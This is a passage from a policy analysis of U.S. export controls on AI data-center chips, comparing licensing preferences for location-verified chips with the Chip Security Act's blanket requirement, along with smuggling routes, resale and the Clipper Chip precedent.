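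In an interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise gave a reasonable expectation for either kind. He said location checks would produce leads and make smugglers spend money to evade them, but that nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter.

Smugglers could also buy ungoverned chips where no license is needed. India is the obvious candidate, because it is the only transit country of the three in Kondi's shipment data without the general license requirement. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

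If half of the diverters moved their orders from Malaysia to India, 5,000 fewer chips would be diverted through Malaysia, but the total number diverted would not change. BIS could mistake this for success if it judged the preference country by country.

### Resale and older chips

An ungoverned chip can change hands long after the maker sells it. A German company could buy 500 without a license and later sell them to a broker in Malaysia. The November rule requires a license for that second sale, but BIS would probably not learn of the sale unless someone applied for one.

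CNAS proposed that BIS require a notice for every export, reexport and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. Smugglers would not file honest notices, but the records would show which company last reported owning a chip that was later found in Shenzhen. The notices would also help with legal resale of governed chips. If a Malaysian company sold its chips to a German one, the chips' replies to the landmark server in Singapore would suddenly take much longer, and the filed notice would explain the delay.

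Chips already abroad are a larger gap. Nvidia did not apply its mining limit to cards it had already sold, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *Nvidia launches dedicated crypto hardware, limited mining capabilities of RTX 3060*, and miners kept paying more for unlimited cards. The same could happen with AI chips, because makers had shipped some 20 million by late 2025 and a preference that applied only to new exports would not affect those chips. Smugglers who found new ungoverned chips hard to get could turn to the used market.

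BIS could encourage owners of older chips to enroll them by easing licensing for future purchases. A Malaysian company with 1,024 H100s might install new firmware if that let it buy its next thousand chips without a license. This would require Nvidia to support verification on older models and would attract only owners who planned to buy more.

### Would ungoverned chips cost more?

An honest Malaysian buyer should pay less for an ungoverned chip than for a governed one, because buying the ungoverned chip means waiting for a license. If a 60-day delay costs $820, as estimated earlier, the discount would be about 3%. A smuggler would pay more for the ungoverned chip, because nobody could detect that it was missing.

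Reported deals give a rough idea of how much more buyers pay for smuggled chips. The chips sent to Russia through India were worth about $37,500 each. Kondi found Chinese universities and research institutions buying 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. These prices are $5,000 to $12,500 above a legal price of $25,000. That difference has to cover the smuggler's costs and profit, including any premium for an ungoverned chip. The comparison is imprecise because the chip models differed and some of the prices may include servers.

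Resellers would be most likely to collect a premium on ungoverned chips, as they did with graphics cards on eBay. Nvidia would not receive any of it unless the company dropped its policy of charging all customers the same price. BIS could still learn from resale prices. If ungoverned chips cost clearly more than governed ones in Kuala Lumpur but not in Frankfurt, buyers in Kuala Lumpur would be paying to avoid location checks, and BIS would have reason to investigate why.

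### Making the ungoverned line harder to use

If chipmakers sell governed and ungoverned chips side by side, BIS could require a minimum share of governed chips, impose a company-wide condition or tighten the rule for ungoverned chips. Congress could also end the practice by requiring location verification on every exported chip, as the Chip Security Act would.

A maker can easily meet a minimum governed share without stopping any smuggling. If 80% of the chips sent to the risky country had to be governed, the maker in the first example would already comply, even though all 10,000 diverted chips come from the ungoverned 20%. The minimum would have to exceed 90% to leave fewer than 10,000 ungoverned chips. A worldwide minimum would be weaker still, because a maker exporting a million chips could govern 80% of them and have 200,000 ungoverned chips left, twice as many chips as the risky country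 buys in total.

Burga's certificate would apply to individual models, so a chipmaker could qualify one model and leave the others unchanged. Under a company-wide condition, it would qualify only if its whole range were governed. Burga hopes for a "race to the top" among chipmakers, but those selling both governed and ungoverned chips would need to compete in this way only for buyers who need licenses.

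A company-wide condition would extend that race to everything a maker exports, if makers accepted it. The maker in the first table would still profit from governing all its exports as long as fewer than about 0.9% of buyers objected. If the condition also covered another three million chips sold at home, the limit would fall to about 0.2%. If objections exceeded the limit, the maker would give up the preference and sell no governed chips anywhere, which is worse for BIS than the maker selling both governed and ungoverned chips.

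The condition would also be hard to define. A maker might still sell an older model that cannot support verification, or it might move its ungoverned products to an affiliate. The condition would also give a maker more to lose from reporting a security flaw, since one failed model could disqualify all its others from the preference.

A stricter rule for ungoverned chips would target the suspect orders most directly. If BIS refused every ungoverned order in the first example, it would block one honest chip for each diverted chip, down from nine before the preference. BIS could reduce the harm further by letting buyers who cannot connect their chips qualify through physical inspections. Fewer honest chips would then remain in the ungoverned line, so the remaining orders would be more suspect.

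Selling governed and ungoverned chips side by side looks like the best of the three options in countries where BIS already requires licenses, and it leaves chipmakers free to sell ungoverned chips in Frankfurt. But it would also encourage smugglers to seek out governed chips and to buy in India. BIS would have to hold exporters responsible for governed chips that never report their location, and require licenses for ungoverned chips in India as well.

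## The Chip Security Act and the choice between preference and requirement

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would require a basic location check on every AI data-center chip exported from the United States, regardless of destination. In early December 2026, lawmakers were adding it to the annual defense bill. Under this requirement, BIS could no longer reward chipmakers for adding a basic check, but it could still reward stronger features. The bill's drafts have mentioned such rewards since July 2025, but they have become vaguer about what the rewards would be.

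### How the bill changed

The AGORA database of AI laws reproduces the first House version, dated 15 May 2025, as *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). It gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. It also required license holders to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with.

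The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised draft dated 15 July, extended the deadline from six months to a year and listed methods that would count. Under its new wording, makers had to ensure that chips were "secured by" a security mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one, so regular visits from an auditor could be enough.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed another version of the Act in March 2026. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes its main duty, which Commerce had to achieve "to the maximum extent practicable": verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the Act to the defense bill with a softer duty that applies only as far as it is consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations. A Secretary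 who recommended only yearly audits could comply by requiring those audits.

| Version | What exported chips would need | Deadline after enactment | Accepted methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Location verification | 180 days | Any feasible software, firmware, hardware or physical method |
| July 2025 draft | Location verification | One year | Audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, delay-based checks, or another method that locates chips with confidence |
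| March 2026 | A way to detect diversion to a destination of concern | One year | About four options, including audits and delay-based checks |
| June 2026 amendment | The same, in line with the Secretary's recommendations | One year | Audits, attestations about chips under secure American control, delay-based checks, or another convincing method |

The June amendment defines destinations of concern as the arms-embargoed countries and any others the Secretary adds. Timing measurements can often meet this narrow test because it doesn't require establishing whether a chip is still in Malaysia.

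Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Chip Security Act, said that chips leaving the United States "should be tagged", but drafts of the Act since July 2025 have not required this. Under those drafts, a chip with no location function could still be exported to Malaysia if the Commerce Department accepted audits of the buyer's site.

The audit option is the weakest part of the bill. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The objection is sound, since the conspirators in the Super Micro case allegedly had replica servers ready for the inspectors. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring surprise visits.

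The reporting duty also became weaker. Under the June text, the final rule "may" require someone to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place. But Commerce's power to collect records grew. The May 2025 bill let it demand information only from holders of a license or other authorization, and the June amendment adds designers, manufacturers, distributors and other sellers. Commerce could use that power to build a register of each chip's location and current user.

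### The December 2026 defense bill

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach other bills to it. By July 2026 they were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures, which Beijing denounced (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged Congress to leave such measures out to avoid harming the AI chip industry.

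On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico, which described this as the first time he had signaled his support. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last that negotiators needed.

On the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion.

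The Act is therefore likely to pass but is not yet law. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 4 December that negotiators could release the text of the defense bill within days, and its wording may differ from the June amendment. Late changes are also possible, given that Nvidia lobbied in 2025, with White House backing, to remove a similar chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defense bill.

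One of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act, could make part of the licensing burden more permanent. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and it also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers. BIS can rewrite its own remote-access rule, but it could not relax a limit that Congress had put into law. (The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment.)

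### What the bill offers in return

The May 2025 bill had no incentive for chipmakers. It directed the Secretary to "develop requirements" for any better security mechanisms he found later. The July draft replaced "requirements" with "incentives". These could include an explicit licensing preference, "expedited license processing procedures" for chips with those mechanisms.

The licensing preference might not have lasted long enough to matter. If the Secretary judged the enhancements appropriate, the same draft would have required him to mandate them within two years of finishing his assessment. After that, every exported chip would have had them, so none could have received faster licensing for having them. A maker that needed three years to develop a secure lock would have finished too late to benefit from the preference.

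The June 2026 amendment uses the word "incentives" for both basic and enhanced mechanisms. For basic ones, it directs the Secretary to "develop incentives for facilitating industry-wide incorporation of such chip security mechanisms". The amendment drops the phrase about faster license processing, so Commerce could satisfy the clause with research grants.

The bill now addresses easier exports only by requiring a report. Within 210 days, the Secretary must send Congress "any recommendations" for changing export controls to allow "more flexibility" about where chips with security mechanisms can go. Since "any" can mean none, the Secretary doesn't have to recommend changes. The deadline is earlier than in the 2025 versions, which asked for such recommendations only after two years and only for enhanced mechanisms.

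If the president signed the June text into law on 20 December 2026, Commerce would face these deadlines:

| Latest date | What Commerce would do |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2026 | Start assessing basic mechanisms and incentives |
| 18 July 2027 | Report to Congress, with any recommendations for easier exports |
| 16 September 2027 | Publish proposed regulations |
| 20 December 2027 | Publish the final rule requiring basic mechanisms |
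| 20 December 2028 | Report on enhanced mechanisms and incentives for them |
| 20 December 2030 | Require enhancements from that first assessment, if it chooses to |

If BIS waited for the July report before easing any licensing rules, chips with basic verification would have an advantage for about five months. A licensing preference for stronger features could last indefinitely, because under the June text the Secretary "may" require them, whereas the July 2025 draft used "shall".

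### What a requirement does to a preference

Once the law requires a check on every exported chip, BIS has no unchecked exports to treat less favorably. The license requirement would still remain, because the June amendment does not remove it.

| Buyer | Rules in early December 2026 | With a license exception for governed chips | Under the June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | License | No license for governed chips | License and a check |
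| American company in Malaysia | Exporter reports | Exporter reports | Exporter reports and a check |
| Indian company in India | No license | No license | A check |
| German company in Germany | No license | No license | A check |
| American company in Texas | No license | No license | No license |

The Malaysian company does worst under a requirement, because it would have to accept checks on its chips and still wait for BIS to approve the order. A preference would give it something in exchange for the checks.

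On the other hand, the Act would cover two routes that a preference limited to countries where chip exports need a license would leave open. Smugglers who moved their purchases from Malaysia to India to avoid location checks would face checks there too. The duty also covers reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it would apply if a German company sold its used chips to a Malaysian broker.

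How well the Act closed smuggling loopholes would depend on which checks Commerce chose. The June text lets the Secretary vary the mechanism by region and by company. If he required weekly delay-based checks in Malaysia but only a yearly audit in India, smugglers would still have a reason to buy in India.

American cloud companies could also comply more easily, by attesting that all their chips were accounted for, if Commerce was satisfied that they kept secure control of them. A Malaysian company running its own data center would probably need audits or delay-based checks. American companies in Malaysia already avoid the license requirement, so this difference would widen their advantage over local competitors.

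Because of these differences, a requirement would not completely end the split between governed and ungoverned chips. Some exported chips would respond to a landmark server every week, while others would have no location function and an auditor would have to check them. BIS could give a license exception to chips with the function and keep ordinary licensing for the rest. A maker that hadn't yet built the function would then get much the same offer as under a preference without the Act.

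If Commerce instead required delay-based checks everywhere, BIS could reserve its license exception for a more demanding feature, such as a lock that slows a diverted chip. In the earlier example, a lock cost $187.5 million a year, including lost sales, and the preference had to prevent the loss of 12.5% of licensed sales to cover its cost. If the law already required the landmark servers, the extra cost would fall to $175 million and the share to 11.7%. The maker would still want a large reward, and BIS could offer one only if it had not already exempted every chip with basic verification.

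The best argument for combining the two policies is that Congress would require the cheap location check that makers can add now, while BIS would use easier licensing to reward the expensive lock that they would not build otherwise. Until a chip with a lock went on sale, though, Malaysian buyers would get no relief from licensing.

Nvidia has introduced its own preference for customers that accept monitoring. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly must join a monitoring program to qualify for official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. BIS could strengthen this incentive by processing licenses faster for customers that join.

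### Is the technology ready?

Tao Burga opposes a blanket duty mainly because it would force makers to adopt security features before they are mature. His conditional controls would let a maker whose feature isn't ready keep selling ordinary chips, with a license where the quota runs out, whereas a blanket duty would require it to ship a feature by the deadline or stop exporting.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, made a similar complaint in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes the association as calling the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

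But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had reacted differently in private, saying things like "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster also has an interest in showing that his bill is practical. Still, Nvidia later decided to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds, which supports his account.

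Burga's objection applied most strongly to the May 2025 bill, which set a 180-day deadline and did not mention audits. The June amendment requires only techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. It also states that it does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A maker whose older chips cannot respond to a landmark server could ask Commerce to accept audits instead.

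These concessions create the opposite risk, that the law will require too little. Makers could keep meeting only the December 2026 standard for years, since Commerce would have no duty to raise it. A licensing preference for stronger mechanisms would give them a reason to exceed that standard.

The Trump administration endorsed location verification in its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, without choosing between a requirement and a preference. The plan recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to ensure that advanced chips are not in countries of concern. The later versions of the Chip Security Act use a similar test.

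The word "explore" created no obligation, and BIS then left proof of location out of its January 2026 rule on chips for China. That record is a good argument for Congress to set a deadline, but a weaker one for a blanket requirement, because Congress could instead order BIS to create a licensing preference by a fixed date.

### Backdoors and the Clipper Chip

Nvidia has publicly objected mainly on security grounds. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that these would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden means of access.

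Delay-based verification has the chip sign a random number for a landmark server, which gives the server no control over the chip's work. Like any added software, the firmware could still contain a flaw that attackers could exploit, so security researchers would need to examine it before millions of chips ran it. Oddly, the June amendment orders a specific study of new vulnerabilities for enhanced mechanisms but not for the basic ones, which would reach every exported chip first.

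The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a set area) or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. This does not prevent Commerce from asking for such features under other powers, so makers may not be fully reassured. The mandate does not cover locks such as kill switches and geofencing, and a voluntary reward would be the more natural way to encourage them.

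Nvidia has compared such features to the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of its key. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen to a call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data meant to give investigators access and still use the chip's encryption.

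The comparison to Clipper fits a backdoor much better than a location check. Clipper was dangerous because anyone who obtained the stored keys could listen to private calls. A landmark server needs no copy of a chip's key, so a thief who broke into the server could not read a customer's data.

Blaze's discovery is more relevant. His forged data let a user appear to comply while defeating the system's purpose. A smuggler could do the same by extracting a chip's key and using it in Singapore to answer challenges.

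Clipper is also weak evidence against a mandate, because the government never made it compulsory. Private customers could refuse to buy it, and most did. If foreign buyers disliked location checks as much, a preference would fail for lack of demand, while a requirement would push some of them toward non-U.S. chips.

### Would verification lead to more exports?

Like the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the 2025 versions of the bill responded to concerns about lost sales by suggesting that more exports could be approved. Their opening findings stated that security mechanisms could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners.

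In a June 2026 letter, companies that sell verification technology predicted faster approvals. They have a commercial interest in the Act, because chipmakers that had to secure every exported chip might buy their products. Their prediction could still be right, but they don't control how fast BIS works.

The prediction is plausible where officials hesitate because they fear diversion, but less so where the delay comes from a staff shortage, because a requirement would give BIS more to do. If makers exported a million chips a year and 1% of those chips missed a monthly report, BIS would have 10,000 chips to investigate each month. At an hour per chip, that would take about 60 people working full time, and BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2024. The workload would grow as more chips accumulated abroad. Unless makers or auditors did most of this work, licensing could slow down.

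A preference would create less of this work because it would cover fewer chips. If 100,000 governed chips a year went to buyers who need licenses, the same failure rate would produce 1,000 reports a month. Each buyer exempted would also reduce the number of applications BIS has to review.

A requirement could cost each chipmaker less in lost sales than its broad coverage suggests, because every American maker would have to comply. A customer who objected to location verification could not simply switch from Nvidia to AMD. The earlier estimate of $150 million, for a maker that exports a million governed chips and loses 1% of its sales, assumed that every objector would leave. If only one in five found an acceptable foreign chip or gave up on the purchase, the loss would be $30 million, though that share is a guess.

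Foreign competition could change this, so the June amendment requires a yearly assessment of that competition. The Secretary could waive the Act's requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and existing export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips. He would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

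Those conditions would make the requirement harder to abandon than an ordinary BIS rule, so chipmakers could plan for it with more confidence. But BIS could still remove the reward for stronger features without asking Congress, either by withdrawing a license exception or by dropping the license requirement that made the exception valuable. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by replacing the request for "any recommendations" with an order to create an exception for chips that meet a published standard and keep it in force for a fixed number of years.
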